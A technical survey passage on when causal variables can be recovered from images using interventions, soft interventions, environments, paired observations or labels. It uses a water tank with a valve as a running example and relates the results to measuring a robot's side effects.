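With n variables and one intervention on each, there are n! − 1 ways to match the folders to variables incorrectly, or more than 3.6 million for ten variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that one perfect intervention per variable is still enough under suitable genericity conditions. Their theorem for any number of variables uses two per variable, and the designers must know which two folders come from interventions on the same variable. For the tank, they would need two months with different valve schedules and two months in which the technician draws hose levels from different distributions. A laboratory would have such pairs if it ran the same apparatus at two settings, even if it didn't know which variable the apparatus affects.

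Pairs help because both members have lost the link to the parents. Dividing one hose folder by the other gives a ratio of two densities of the level, in which the valve does not appear:

q̃(z_π(i)) / q̃′(z_π(i)) = p̃_i(ψ_i(z)) / p̃_i′(ψ_i(z))

The prime marks the second intervention on the same variable, and π(i) is the candidate's label for variable i. If the ratio's derivative is never zero, differentiating shows that V_i depends only on z_π(i). This argument applies to all variables at once, regardless of their positions in the graph, and requires neither observational data nor a genericity condition.

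There may be more pairs than variables. A candidate cannot assign two pairs for the same true variable V_i to different learned variables z_j and z_k, because V_i would then be a function of z_j alone and also of z_k alone, so it would have to be constant.

Conditional independence determines the graph. Suppose the true graph has an arrow from V_i to V_j and the candidate's graph lacks it. In a folder where the intervention has cut V_i off from its causes, the candidate implies that its versions of V_i and V_j are independent given the parents of the second. Elementwise functions preserve conditional independence, so the same independence would hold for the true variables, which contradicts faithfulness.

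### Fewer interventions under stronger assumptions

Restricting the camera or the mechanisms shrinks the set of maps that the folders have to exclude. If both are linear, covariances are sufficient. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, work with the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. It is a sum with one term for each mechanism. In the tank, the noises are U₁ = V₁ and U₂ = V₂ − 2V₁, with coefficients (1, 0) and (−2, 1), so the precision matrix is

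(1, 0)ᵀ(1, 0) + (−2, 1)ᵀ(−2, 1)

An intervention on one variable replaces one term of the precision matrix. Suppose the new valve schedule doubles the spread of the openings (changing only their average would not affect the covariances). The first vector becomes (½, 0), a multiple of the old one, so the change in the precision matrix has rank one. The hose replaces the second vector, (−2, 1), with (0, ½), which points in a different direction, so the change has rank two. A linear camera alters the entries of these differences but not their ranks. We can therefore tell from the images which folder comes from an intervention on a variable without parents, and the rank-one difference also gives the combination of pixels that tracks the valve. Subtracting the right multiple of the valve's term from the hose folder's precision matrix leaves another rank-one matrix, which gives the combination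 that tracks the level. For larger graphs, Squires and colleagues start with the variables without parents and work down, projecting out the directions they have already found.

One perfect intervention on each variable, together with ordinary data, is provably sufficient to recover the variables up to order and scale. This many interventions are also necessary in the worst case, because with any fewer, some systems and choices of target remain ambiguous. In one numerical example, a cause Z₂ affects Z₁ with coefficient −1, and the only intervention changes the variance of Z₂. A second model, with no arrow between Z₂ and Z₁ and a different mixing matrix, gives exactly the same covariance matrices for both the ordinary and the interventional data.

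*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) allows the camera to be a polynomial and places no restriction on the graph, which may even contain loops. The argument first reduces the ambiguity to an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant. If there is one latent variable z, and the true and learned decoders both have degree two, then equal reconstructions force the learned variable ẑ and its square to be polynomials in z of degree at most two. If ẑ had degree two, its square would have degree four, so ẑ must have degree one. The general version requires at least as many pixels as the polynomial has terms, which is 286 for ten variables and degree three.

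The remaining step uses interventions that hold a variable constant, known as do-interventions. Suppose a folder shows the tank with the level at exactly 30 centimetres, and the training procedure requires one output of the encoder to be constant throughout that folder. This output is an affine function of valve and level, and the valve still moves, so the valve's coefficient must be zero and the output is the level up to shift and scale. The proof uses only the set of possible states, known as the support, not how often each state occurs. In a plot of valve against level, the states in the folder lie on a line parallel to the valve axis, and the constraint means the encoder must map them to a line that is also parallel to an axis.

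With polynomial mixing, Ahuja and colleagues can recover the variables up to order, shift and scale without interventions, provided the range of possible values for each variable never depends on the others. The variables can still be statistically dependent. This extends the result for linear ICA. For general smooth mixing, they need many do-interventions on the same variable, each setting it to a different constant, and they recover that variable only approximately.

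In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) allow any camera that is differentiable and one-to-one, but they require linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise, which the tank has. The logarithm of W, computed above, is the log-odds that a photograph comes from the hose folder rather than the ordinary one. It is a quadratic function of valve and level, whatever the camera does to them. The quadratic part has the same low rank as the difference of precision matrices in the linear case, which constrains the shape of the sets of photographs with equal log-odds. Buchholz and colleagues use these shapes to prove that any two solutions differ by a linear map, and the argument of Squires and colleagues then removes the blends. One perfect intervention per variable is again enough. Only order and scale remain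 undetermined, because a nonlinear function of a Gaussian variable is generally not Gaussian.

The proof also suggests training a network to tell each intervention folder from the ordinary one, with a last layer that has the quadratic form the log-odds must take. Buchholz and colleagues found the loss hard to minimise unless the interventions also shifted the average, although the theorem does not require a shift. Their counterexamples show that the result fails if the noise may have any distribution, and that it fails for do-interventions. Do-interventions do suffice when the camera is polynomial, so whether an experiment is informative depends on what its designers assume about the camera.

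### Sparse differences between gradients

The score function of a density, which is unrelated to an impact score, is the gradient of the density's logarithm. Varıcı and colleagues base both a proof and an algorithm on how it changes between folders. Taking the logarithm turns the product of mechanisms into a sum, so subtracting the scores of two folders cancels every mechanism they share. Only the mechanism of the intervened variable remains, and it involves only that variable and its parents, so all other coordinates of the difference are zero.

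In the tank, subtracting the valve folder's score from the ordinary one gives (−1, 0), because the valve has no parents. For the hose folder the result is

(2(v₂ − 2v₁), −(v₂ − 2v₁) + v₂/4)

in which both coordinates are generally nonzero, because the valve is a parent of the level. Now compare two hose folders, with standard deviations 2 and 3. Neither mechanism mentions the valve, and the difference is (0, −5v₂/36). Two perfect interventions on the same variable thus change a single coordinate of the score.

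A wrong encoder breaks this pattern. If its outputs are V₁ and V₂ − 2V₁, the difference between the two hose folders is (−5v₂/18, −5v₂/36), and both coordinates are nonzero. We can therefore search for the encoder that makes the differences as sparse as possible. For n pairs of folders, Varıcı and colleagues prove that every valid encoder produces at least n nonzero entries in total. They also prove that an encoder with exactly n, with each pair changing a different coordinate, recovers the variables up to order and elementwise functions.

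The algorithm estimates the score differences of the images once. For each candidate encoder, it multiplies them by the transposed Jacobian of the matching decoder to get the differences in that candidate's coordinates. This works because the determinant from the change of variables is the same in both folders and cancels. Once the encoder is fixed, the algorithm finds the parents of each intervened variable by comparing its folder with the ordinary one, because the scores differ only in the coordinates of that variable and its parents.

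When ordinary data is available, this approach requires neither faithfulness nor knowledge of which folders form a pair, both of which von Kügelgen and colleagues assume. The designers have two sets of n folders, and each set has one intervention per variable in an unknown order. The algorithm tries the possible pairings, and Varıcı and colleagues prove that a wrong pairing always violates the algorithm's constraints. One constraint is that the two folders in a pair must change the same coordinates relative to ordinary data. The search can require a lot of computation because there are n! pairings to try, and in practice the guarantee also depends on how well one can estimate scores from samples.

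Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) prove in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* that one perfect intervention per variable is enough for a linear camera, with no restriction on the mechanisms beyond smoothness and positive densities. They also show that if the pairs are known, the interventions alone recover the variables, and ordinary data are needed only to recover the graph.

| Result | Camera | Latent model | Perfect interventions | What remains |
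|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One per variable | Order and scale |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Any | One per variable | Order and scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Any, loops allowed | One per variable, holding it constant | Order, shift and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Any smooth | Linear Gaussian | One per variable | Order and scale |
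| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Any smooth | Any generic | One per variable | Order and elementwise functions |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Any smooth | Any faithful | Two per variable, known pairs | Order and elementwise functions |
| Varıcı and colleagues | Any smooth | Any | Two per variable, unknown pairs | Order and elementwise functions |

All the cameras in the table are one-to-one, and every result except the one with known pairs also uses ordinary data. The last column matters for an impact measure because adjusting λ is enough to correct plain distance in the water level if only scale remains. If any elementwise function may remain, a rise of ten centimetres could count for more in a full tank than in an empty one, depending on the training run, and no single λ would correct that.

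### Where recovery fails

If nobody ever uses the hose, the level's mechanism is the same in every folder. A model can then keep the valve and replace the level with any smooth function of valve and level that is invertible in the level. The replacement also responds to the valve in the same way in every folder, so the model still fits all the photographs. One such replacement is the noise U₂, which does not change when the robot opens the valve, so an impact measure built on it would miss a flood caused that way. More months of new valve schedules would not rule out these replacements. This is a problem for measuring side effects, because people are often least willing to disturb the things they most want to protect.

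If one variable is never intervened on, the ambiguity may be limited to that variable. The valve folder still identifies the valve if the designers know which variable the folder concerns, and Ahuja and colleagues' theorem recovers each variable held constant, whatever happened to the others. If the only intervention is on the level instead, Squires and colleagues show that the target and the arrow can still be identified in a linear model. Their preliminary calculations suggest that the coefficients and the camera remain ambiguous.

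The number of latent variables can also be a problem. In the linear model it equals the rank of the precision matrix, and Buchholz and colleagues recover it as part of their theorem. Von Kügelgen and colleagues have to assume it, though they suggest estimating it from the dimension of the surface that the images occupy. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because the noises U₁ and U₂ must be independent. If a heatwave makes people open the valve and also lowers the pressure in the supply pipe, the heatwave has to become a third latent variable. The camera must then show it, because the mixing function must be one-to-one. Including every common cause makes independence more plausible, but it makes it less plausible that the camera shows all the latent variables.

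Designers may be able to recover the parameters of a linear model even when the mixing function is not one-to-one. Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal (2024), in *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants*, allow more latent variables than observed ones and recover the parameters from one perfect intervention per latent variable. Their method uses higher-order cumulants, statistics beyond the covariance that are zero for Gaussian variables, so the variables must be non-Gaussian. To compute its penalty, however, a robot would need to know the state behind a single observation, and the parameters don't determine that state.

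Most of these theorems also require each folder to differ from ordinary operation in exactly one mechanism. In Squires and colleagues' example, cells are exposed to different small molecules, and each molecule would have to disrupt a single cellular mechanism. They don't expect every molecule to do this, but they suggest keeping the ones that do, and they provide a statistical test for some consequences of the assumption. In the tank, the assumption would fail if a technician knocked the valve handle whenever the hose was attached, because both mechanisms would change in the same folder. Of the results in the table, only Ahuja and colleagues' still applies in this case, because it requires the level to stay constant and lets the valve's distribution change freely.

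## Which variables stay mixed when interventions are soft or environments are arbitrary

The hose folder separated the water level from the valve because the technician had disconnected the inlet pipe. Many real interventions don't disconnect a variable from its causes. In genetics, for example, RNA interference makes a gene less active, but other genes still regulate it. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes such soft interventions as commonplace in genomics. Suppose the designers have no hose folder, only photographs from ordinary operation, from the new valve schedule, and from some months in which the pipe or the supply pressure behaved differently.

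### The level, or the part of it that the valve does not explain

Take again the month in which only the supply pressure becomes more variable, so that U₂ has, say, standard deviation 2 instead of 1. Two models fit every folder:

with an arrow: latent variables (v₁, v₂), image f(v₁, v₂)
without an arrow: latent variables (v₁, u₂), image f(v₁, 2v₁ + u₂)

In the model without an arrow, the coordinate u₂ is the part of the level that the valve does not explain. In both models, exactly one mechanism changes per folder, and the resulting photographs are the same. Without the arrow, the month of unsteady pressure counts as a perfect intervention, because U₂ has no parents. Designers who mistook that month for a perfect intervention could therefore apply the theorems of the previous section and conclude that the valve has no effect on the level. A month with a different average pressure would not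 distinguish the models either, since both can account for the shift.

The month of limescale is more informative, because it changes the valve's effect on the level from 2 to 1. Let a candidate model replace the level by W = V₂ − cV₁, for some number c. Then

ordinary: W = (2 − c)V₁ + U₂
limescale: W = (1 − c)V₁ + U₂

No choice of c makes both coefficients zero, so every candidate of this kind needs an arrow from the valve to its other variable. The limescale therefore determines the graph but not c. With c = −1, for example, the coefficients are 3 and 2, and the candidate is as good a causal model as the true one. More months with other amounts of limescale would not determine c either, because they only add coefficients from which the candidate again subtracts c. When the robot opens the valve by one unit, the level rises by 2 and W rises by 2 − c, so an impact score computed from W would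 depend on the arbitrary choice of c.

Soft interventions do not work nearly as well as perfect ones, even though they can approximate them as closely as one likes. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) note in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* that one might expect otherwise. Suppose limescale nearly blocks the pipe, so that V₂ := 0.001V₁ + U₂. For c = −1 the candidate's coefficient in that month is 1.001, and the photographs don't show that 0.001 is the right value. Designers who inspected the pipe and found it nearly blocked could get close to the true level by choosing the candidate whose W depends least on the valve in that folder, but they could not learn of the blockage from the images.

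### Which parents can mix in

The tank is the smallest case of a general pattern. Write pa(j) for the parents of V_j and ch(j) for its children, the variables it directly causes. A parent of V_j surrounds it if that parent also directly causes every child of V_j:

sur(j) = { i in pa(j) : ch(j) ⊆ ch(i) }

Under the surrounded-node ambiguity, the learned version of V_j can be a function of V_j and the variables in sur(j), as long as the whole map is smooth and invertible. The variables may also change order, but the graph must stay the same apart from the relabelling. V_j is hard to separate from a surrounding parent because any effect of V_j on a child could equally be an effect of that parent.

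The water level has no children, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so sur(2) = {1}. The valve has no parents, so sur(1) is empty. The learned valve is therefore a function of the true valve alone, but the learned level may also depend on the true valve. Similarly, any variable with no children is surrounded by all its parents, so its learned version may depend on them too. This complicates measuring side effects, which are often final outcomes.

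Adding a float gauge to the tank, with a needle whose position V₃ depends on the level, makes the graph the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃. The level surrounds the needle, so sur(3) = {2}. But the valve no longer surrounds the level, because the level directly causes the needle's position and the valve does not. Both sur(1) and sur(2) are empty, so the learned level must be a function of the true level alone.

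A short calculation shows how the needle protects the level. Let V₃ := kV₂ + U₃, where k differs between folders because someone has adjusted the gauge. Suppose a candidate uses W₂ = V₂ + bV₁ in place of the level. Substituting gives

V₃ = kW₂ − kbV₁ + U₃

so the needle now depends directly on the valve, which the chain forbids. The candidate could try to cancel the extra term by redefining the needle as V₃ + eV₁ with e = kb. However, e is part of the encoder and has to be the same in every folder, whereas kb changes with k. The cancellation works only if b = 0 or if nobody ever adjusts the gauge. Redefining the needle to include some of the level as well does not change this conclusion.

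### One soft intervention per variable

The candidate could instead include the extra arrow, so that the valve moves the needle directly. With only one soft intervention per variable, the photographs cannot rule this out, because only one mechanism still changes in each folder, as in the true model. The candidate's level may then contain some of the valve, and its needle may contain some of both the valve and the level.

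Varici and colleagues prove that, with a linear camera, ordinary data and one soft intervention per variable are enough to recover each variable up to a linear mixture with its ancestors, meaning its parents, their parents and so on. They are also enough to recover the graph up to transitive closure, which adds an arrow from every variable to each of its descendants. In the gauge example, the designers would learn that the valve comes before the level and the level before the needle, but not whether the valve also acts on the needle directly. The theorem holds for mechanisms of any form. A better method could not improve on this result without further assumptions, because Squires and colleagues had already shown that nothing finer is possible for linear Gaussian models.

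Even this much requires the intervention to change the right thing. Varici and colleagues require the score's changes in the coordinates of the target and of each parent to be linearly independent. Subtracting the score of the month of unsteady pressure from the ordinary one gives

(1.5(v₂ − 2v₁), −0.75(v₂ − 2v₁))

where the valve's coordinate is always −2 times the level's, so the condition fails. For the limescale month the difference is (v₂ − 3v₁, v₁), and the condition holds. In a linear Gaussian model it holds exactly when the intervention changes the weight of the parent in question, which is why the limescale revealed the arrow and the pressure did not.

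Nonlinear mechanisms can allow stronger recovery. If the score difference for each intervention spans one independent direction for each of the target's parents and one for the target itself, Varici and colleagues recover the full graph, and each variable mixes only with its surrounding parents. A linear Gaussian mechanism never produces more than two directions, so it can't meet this condition for any variable with two or more parents. Two-layer neural networks can. The condition rules out the candidate with the extra arrow, because the needle has two parents there and would need three directions, but the score difference has only two. However, the condition is an assumption about the real tank. If the valve did act on the needle, and all the mechanisms were linear, a chain with a differently mixed level would generally fit the same folders, and the designers would wrongly prefer it.

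Under the stronger condition, the learned variables satisfy all the conditional independences that the true graph implies, so testing for these independences will not detect a learned level variable that is mixed with the valve variable.

### Environments in which everything may change

Jin and Syrgkanis drop the requirement that each environment differ in just one mechanism. In their linear setting, all the weights and noise levels may change between environments. Only the mapping from latent variables to observations, the causal graph and the shapes of the noise distributions stay fixed. This setting suits photographs from ten different buildings better than photographs from ten controlled experiments.

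This result requires at least n environments for n variables. The noise terms must be independent, at most one may be Gaussian, and no two may have the same distribution. The weights on each variable's parents must also vary in every direction across environments. For a variable with two parents, the pairs of weights cannot all lie on one line, so there must be at least three different pairs. Under these conditions, the data determine the graph completely and the variables up to the surrounded-node ambiguity.

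Independent component analysis does the first part of the work. Applied to each folder separately, it recovers the noises rather than the causal variables, as in a single dataset. For the tank, now with suitable non-Gaussian noises, it finds

ordinary: V₁ and V₂ − 2V₁
limescale: V₁ and V₂ − V₁

up to scale. The different shapes of the two noise distributions show which component in one folder corresponds to which in the other. The valve's noise is the same combination both times and so spans a line. The level's noise spans a plane. In general the dimension is the number of parents plus one, which is how the arrows become visible.

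The level's plane contains both the level and the valve, so the plane alone doesn't determine which direction is the level. With the gauge attached and k varying, the needle's noise V₃ − kV₂ spans a second plane, which contains the level and the needle. The level must lie in both planes, so it lies on the single line where they meet. In any graph, intersecting a variable's span with the spans of all its children leaves the variable itself and exactly those parents that surround it.

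Jin and Syrgkanis also prove a converse. For any linear model and any environments that meet their conditions, another model with the same graph meets the same conditions and fits equally well, but each of its learned variables depends on all its surrounding parents. This is true even if every environment is a soft intervention on a single variable, so collecting more folders of soft-intervention data can't remove the ambiguity. A perfect intervention on the level can, because it makes the level independent of the valve, while a blend of the two would still depend on the valve.

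Recovering the variables takes fewer environments when the environments are diverse than when each targets one variable. A soft intervention on one variable changes only that variable's weights, and in the worst case the number of such interventions has to grow with the square of the number of variables. Ten arbitrary environments can be enough for ten variables. In the linear setting of Lee and colleagues, the number of interventions grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Each intervention may affect several variables, and the targets may be unknown. The guarantee is weaker if the map from variables to observations is linear but the mechanisms are unrestricted. According to *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025), soft interventions on unknown groups of variables then give recovery only up to ancestors, whereas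 perfect interventions on unknown groups give it up to order and scale.

Jin and Syrgkanis simulated random linear models with five, eight or ten variables and applied an algorithm based on intersecting spans. It recovered about 80% of the models, with a median error below 1%, not counting the mixtures that the theory allows. The distance from the true variables was similarly small for variables without surrounding parents, but much larger for the others, often close to its maximum of 1. The algorithm accepts any direction in the final intersection, so a coordinate meant for the level can consist almost entirely of the valve. The dimension of each span has to be estimated from noisy data, and the results were quite sensitive to the threshold used to decide it.

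### A camera of unknown form

Jin and Syrgkanis extend the result to any smooth causal mechanisms and any smooth, one-to-one function from the variables to the observations, but they no longer allow arbitrary environments. They require several soft interventions on each variable and knowledge of which environments share a target. The data then determine the graph, and determine the variables up to the surrounded-node ambiguity. Here too, the data cannot resolve that ambiguity, even if one also assumes faithfulness.

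Knowing which datasets share an intervention target is a strong requirement. Ng and colleagues prove that, for interventions on single variables, it amounts to knowing the targets themselves, up to the order of the variables. Their theorem doesn't need this knowledge and allows several mechanisms to change at once, but it assumes that each variable is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise, whose level may also depend on the parents.

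The argument uses derivatives of the log density. If the mixed second derivative with respect to two variables is zero everywhere, these variables are independent given all the others. This gives an undirected network of links, but no arrows, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Third derivatives supply the direction. A variable without children appears in the log density only through the term

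−(v_j − f_j(parents))² / 2σ²

whose second derivative with respect to v_j is the constant −1/σ², so differentiating once more gives zero. For a variable with children, the third derivatives generally do not vanish if the mechanisms are curved. The method therefore looks for a childless variable, takes its neighbours in the network as its parents, sets it aside and repeats the search among the rest.

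If all the mechanisms are linear, every third derivative vanishes and the method has nothing to work with. The tank would qualify only if the valve's effect on the level were nonlinear in at least some folders. The theorem also needs many environments, at least

3n + 3E + T − 2S + 1

where E is the number of links in the undirected network, T the number of triangles in it and S the number of childless variables. That makes 8 for the tank, and 284 for ten variables that are all linked to one another. Earlier work with equally general environments and cameras needed fewer (6 for the tank), but it recovered only the undirected network and left more mixing. If two valves feed one tank, for instance, that earlier result allows all three learned variables to be blends of all three true ones. Ng and colleagues recover each valve separately, and only the level may contain the others.

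The published version of the paper described the remaining ambiguity differently and called its result stronger than Jin and Syrgkanis's. A revised version withdraws that claim because the new definition simplifies to the surrounded-node ambiguity.

| Result | Camera | Latent model | Environments | Graph | Each variable may mix with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Any | One soft intervention per variable | Transitive closure | Its ancestors |
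| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Sufficiently nonlinear | One soft intervention per variable | Full | Its surrounding parents |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Linear | Linear, non-Gaussian | At least n, arbitrary | Full | Its surrounding parents |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Any smooth | Any smooth | Several soft interventions per variable, known groups | Full | Its surrounding parents |
| Ng and colleagues | Any smooth | Nonlinear with Gaussian noise | Many, arbitrary | Full | Its surrounding parents |

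### Recovering blocks

Designers who have too few environments to separate individual variables may still be able to recover groups of them, or blocks, a weaker result that Li and colleagues describe. Each learned block is then an invertible function of one true block, such as "the tank" or "the lighting".

Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, ask when this is possible for the block of all variables that at least one intervention targets. Each intervention may be soft and target several unknown variables at once. Instead of requiring the pairs of perfect interventions from the previous section, they set two conditions on the interventions as a whole. The block must contain all the parents of its members, and the folders' score differences must together span as many directions as the block has variables.

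Suppose a lamp of varying brightness V₃ hangs over the original tank, without the gauge, and no intervention affects it. The valve folder and the limescale folder give the score differences

(−1, 0, 0) and (v₂ − 3v₁, v₁, 0)

which span the two directions of the tank for almost every state. Now take a candidate model whose score differences also occupy just two coordinates, z₁ and z₂. Let d₁ and d₂ be the entries of one such difference. By the chain rule, the lamp's entry in the true score difference is

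d₁ · ∂z₁/∂v₃ + d₂ · ∂z₂/∂v₃ = 0

This holds in both folders. Because their differences point in different directions, both derivatives must be zero, so the learned block does not depend on the lamp. The remaining coordinate has no such guarantee and may depend partly on the tank.

This argument needs the condition on parents. If the only folders were months of limescale, the target would be the level alone, but the score differences would also involve the valve. A block containing only the level would then be no more secure than before. Separating the tank from the lamp may be enough for a robot that must leave the tank alone altogether, but it would not be enough for one that is allowed to turn the valve and must not raise the level.

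### Common causes that the camera does not show

All these results require independent noise terms. The heatwave in the previous section made people open the valve and also lowered the supply pressure, so it violates this requirement unless it is visible to the camera. *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems* (Li, Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) allows such hidden common causes and assumes nothing about the camera except that it is smooth and invertible.

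Their example comes from epilepsy research. Sleep affects how well a drug works, and the drug affects seizures. Socioeconomic factors influence both sleep and the choice of drug, but they are not among the variables that generate the brain recordings. Sleep duration varies between countries, and hospitals have recordings of patients under different treatments. A researcher who wants to simulate the drug's effect on the recordings needs a drug variable that isn't mixed with sleep, but may not mind if it is mixed with seizures.

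A set of target variables is disentangled from another set if, in every model that fits the data and the assumed graph, the learned targets depend only on true variables outside that other set. Given the graph and a list of which mechanisms change in which dataset, an algorithm works out which pairs of variables it can guarantee are disentangled. The datasets can come from any combination of places and interventions. For each learned variable, the algorithm lists the true variables it may contain, which need not follow the pattern of ancestors or surrounding parents.

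However, the designers must supply the latent graph, including the hidden common causes, whereas the other methods in this section try to learn it. That is realistic for sleep and seizures, where doctors have names for the variables and some idea of how they interact, but less so for a robot in an unfamiliar building.

### Variables with a few possible values

Most of the ambiguity so far depends on the variables being continuous. The number c in V₂ − cV₁ can take any value because the level can. In *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) study latent variables that take only a few values, mainly 0 and 1, and need neither interventions nor several environments.

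If the valve is either open or closed and the level is either high or low, the tank has four states, and an indeterminacy transformation can only rearrange them. Of the 24 possible rearrangements, 8 keep the variables separate, at most swapping them or flipping their values. The other 16 mix the variables, for example by replacing the level with a variable that records whether the valve and level match (open and high, or closed and low).

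A sparse measurement graph, in which each observed quantity depends directly on only some of the latent variables, helps exclude these mixtures. A patch of the image that depends only on the level would depend on both variables after the replacement. The observed quantities must also be independent of one another given the latent variables, and each must follow a known family of distributions. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild further conditions, a single dataset then determines the distribution of the latent variables and their links to the observations, up to the order of the latent variables. The result is generic, meaning it may fail for a set of parameter values of measure zero.

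The estimation procedure recovers the latent graph only up to Markov equivalence, so the designers would learn which photographs show a high level but not whether the valve causes it.

The advantage over continuous models is that each value has a fixed meaning. Zhang and colleagues argue that cutting a learned continuous variable at a threshold does not give its values fixed meanings, because the threshold's meaning changes with the variable's scale. But a binary water level distinguishes only high from low, so a robot could raise the water a long way without changing the variable's value. The approach fits best where the states are already discrete. In educational testing, one of their applications, a latent variable represents whether a student has mastered a skill.

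## Recovering variables from paired observations, side information and redundancy

Suppose the designers' folders held paired photographs instead of unpaired ones. In each pair, one photograph was taken just before somebody changed something in the tank and the other just after, and everything else stayed the same.

### Photographs before and after a change

Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, assume that each pair arises as follows.

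1. Draw the noise terms, compute the variables from them and take a photograph.
2. Pick one variable at random, or none.
3. Give that variable a new random value that does not depend on its parents, and keep the noise terms of all the other variables.
4. Recompute everything downstream and take the second photograph.

Nobody records which variable changed. The theorem requires every variable to change sometimes, the variables to be real numbers, and the mechanisms and the camera to be smooth and invertible. The pairs then determine the graph, and determine the variables up to order and elementwise functions. This holds for any number of variables and any form of mechanism. The comparable theorems for unpaired folders needed two perfect interventions per variable when there were more than two variables.

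The shared noise is what makes pairs so informative. In the tank, a pair amounts to four numbers, the valve opening and level before (v₁, v₂) and after (ṽ₁, ṽ₂). They satisfy

valve changed: ṽ₂ − 2ṽ₁ = v₂ − 2v₁
level changed: ṽ₁ = v₁

because turning the valve leaves U₂ alone and the hose leaves the valve alone. Each equation describes a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space, and almost no pair lies on both. Any other model that fits the pairs must map these surfaces onto its own, which settles which learned variable goes with which true one. The rest of the proof resembles the argument for the hose folder. The new level is independent of the earlier state in both models, so the learned level can't depend on the valve.

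That step needs perfect interventions, which Brehmer and colleagues call arguably the biggest mismatch between their assumptions and real systems. Their counterexample for soft interventions replaces the level with V₂ + V₁ and adjusts the level's mechanism to match, both before and after the intervention. This is one of the blends that the limescale example also did not rule out.

The step also needs variables that take values on a line. For example, it fails when the variables are the angles of two dials, where the second dial follows the first with some slack and interventions spin either dial to a uniformly random angle. The second dial can then be described by its angle relative to the first. Turning the first dial leaves this relative angle unchanged, and spinning the second makes it uniformly random, so a model with no arrow between the two variables fits every pair. This works because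 the uniform distribution on a circle is unchanged by any rotation, so the amount of rotation can depend on the first dial.

Brehmer and colleagues found that a network which learned the variables and graph together often got stuck on a wrong graph. Their better method learns the noise terms first. If the network encodes both photographs as (V₁, V₂ − 2V₁), only the first coordinate changes when the valve moves, and only the second when the hose is used, so it can infer the intervention's target from the pair. It then looks for a transformation that makes each variable's new value independent of the other noise terms. For the second coordinate, that means adding back 2V₁, which gives the level. On simulated images of a robot arm pressing lights that could switch one another on, the method scored 0.97 out of 1 for separating the variables, against 0.34 for a method that assumed independent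 factors. It worked reliably with up to about ten variables in simpler simulations, but had difficulty when the lights were only on or off instead of varying in brightness.

Separate datasets are much easier to collect than pairs, because they only have to share mechanisms, whereas the photographs in a pair have to share the values of the noise. The second photograph is taken later, and if the supply pressure drifts in the meantime, the valve pairs no longer lie on a surface. Brehmer and colleagues think that real sequences are unlikely to match their set-up exactly, and leave open whether it is a useful approximation. A more basic difficulty is that two causal models can imply the same distributions before and after every intervention but different distributions over pairs, because the noise enters them in different ways. Unpaired data therefore cannot be used to test assumptions about pairs.

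Pairs of this kind would be ideal for an impact measure because they show an outcome and its do-nothing baseline under the same noise. An ordinary before-and-after video does this only if nothing would have changed without the action, so it has the same weakness as using the starting state as the baseline.

### Labels and time stamps

Side information is usually cheaper. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, suppose that every observation comes with a second observed variable u, such as a time stamp, a class label or the previous frame of a video. It works like the name of a folder, but it may take many values. Their model, the identifiable variational autoencoder or iVAE, assumes that the latent variables are independent of one another once u is known, and that each has a density of the form

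p(z_i | u) = Q_i(z_i) / N_i(u) · exp( T_i1(z_i) · λ_i1(u) + … + T_ik(z_i) · λ_ik(u) )

The functions T are the k sufficient statistics for each variable, and the weights λ(u) determine how the distribution changes with the label. Q_i is a fixed function, and N_i(u) makes the density integrate to one. For a Gaussian variable whose mean and variance both depend on u, the statistics are z and z², so k = 2.

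Suppose two models fit the data, with latent codes z and z̃ for the same image. Take the log density for one label and subtract the log density for a reference label u₀. The camera's determinant and the Q terms cancel, as shared factors did when we divided one folder by another, and what remains is

T(z) · [λ(u) − λ(u₀)] = T̃(z̃) · [λ̃(u) − λ̃(u₀)] + constant

where T collects all nk statistics. Each further label gives one linear equation. Solving for nk statistics takes nk independent equations, so the theorem asks for nk + 1 labels whose weights differ in enough directions. That makes 5 for two Gaussian variables with changing means and variances, and 21 for ten. The solution is

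T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c

for some invertible matrix A and constant vector c. This is an affine ambiguity, but it applies to the statistics and not directly to the variables.

How much A can mix the variables depends on what changes with the label. If only the variances change, the statistic is z², and a blend would have to resemble z̃₁² = z₁² + z₂². Then z̃₁ would be zero only at a single point, but a coordinate of a smooth invertible map is zero along a whole curve, so no such map can produce this blend. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that A can only reorder the variables when k = 1 and the statistics both rise and fall, as z² does. The same is true for k ≥ 2 if the statistics and the camera are smooth enough. But if the variables are Gaussian and only their means change, the statistic is z itself, and a rotation can't be ruled out.

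In simulations with five sources and 40 time segments, the iVAE's variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true sources, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed the result for discrete observations in the published paper, but later withdrew that part because of an error in the proof. Their experiments suggest that recovery may still be possible. Xi and Bloem-Reddy explain that it is hard because only the average probability of white can be learned from a pixel that is either black or white, and many latent distributions share that average.

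The assumption of independence given the label is a bigger problem for causal variables, because the valve and the level depend on each other within every month. If the months differ only in the valve schedule and the supply pressure, the noises U₁ and U₂ satisfy the iVAE's assumptions and the level does not, so the method would return the noises.

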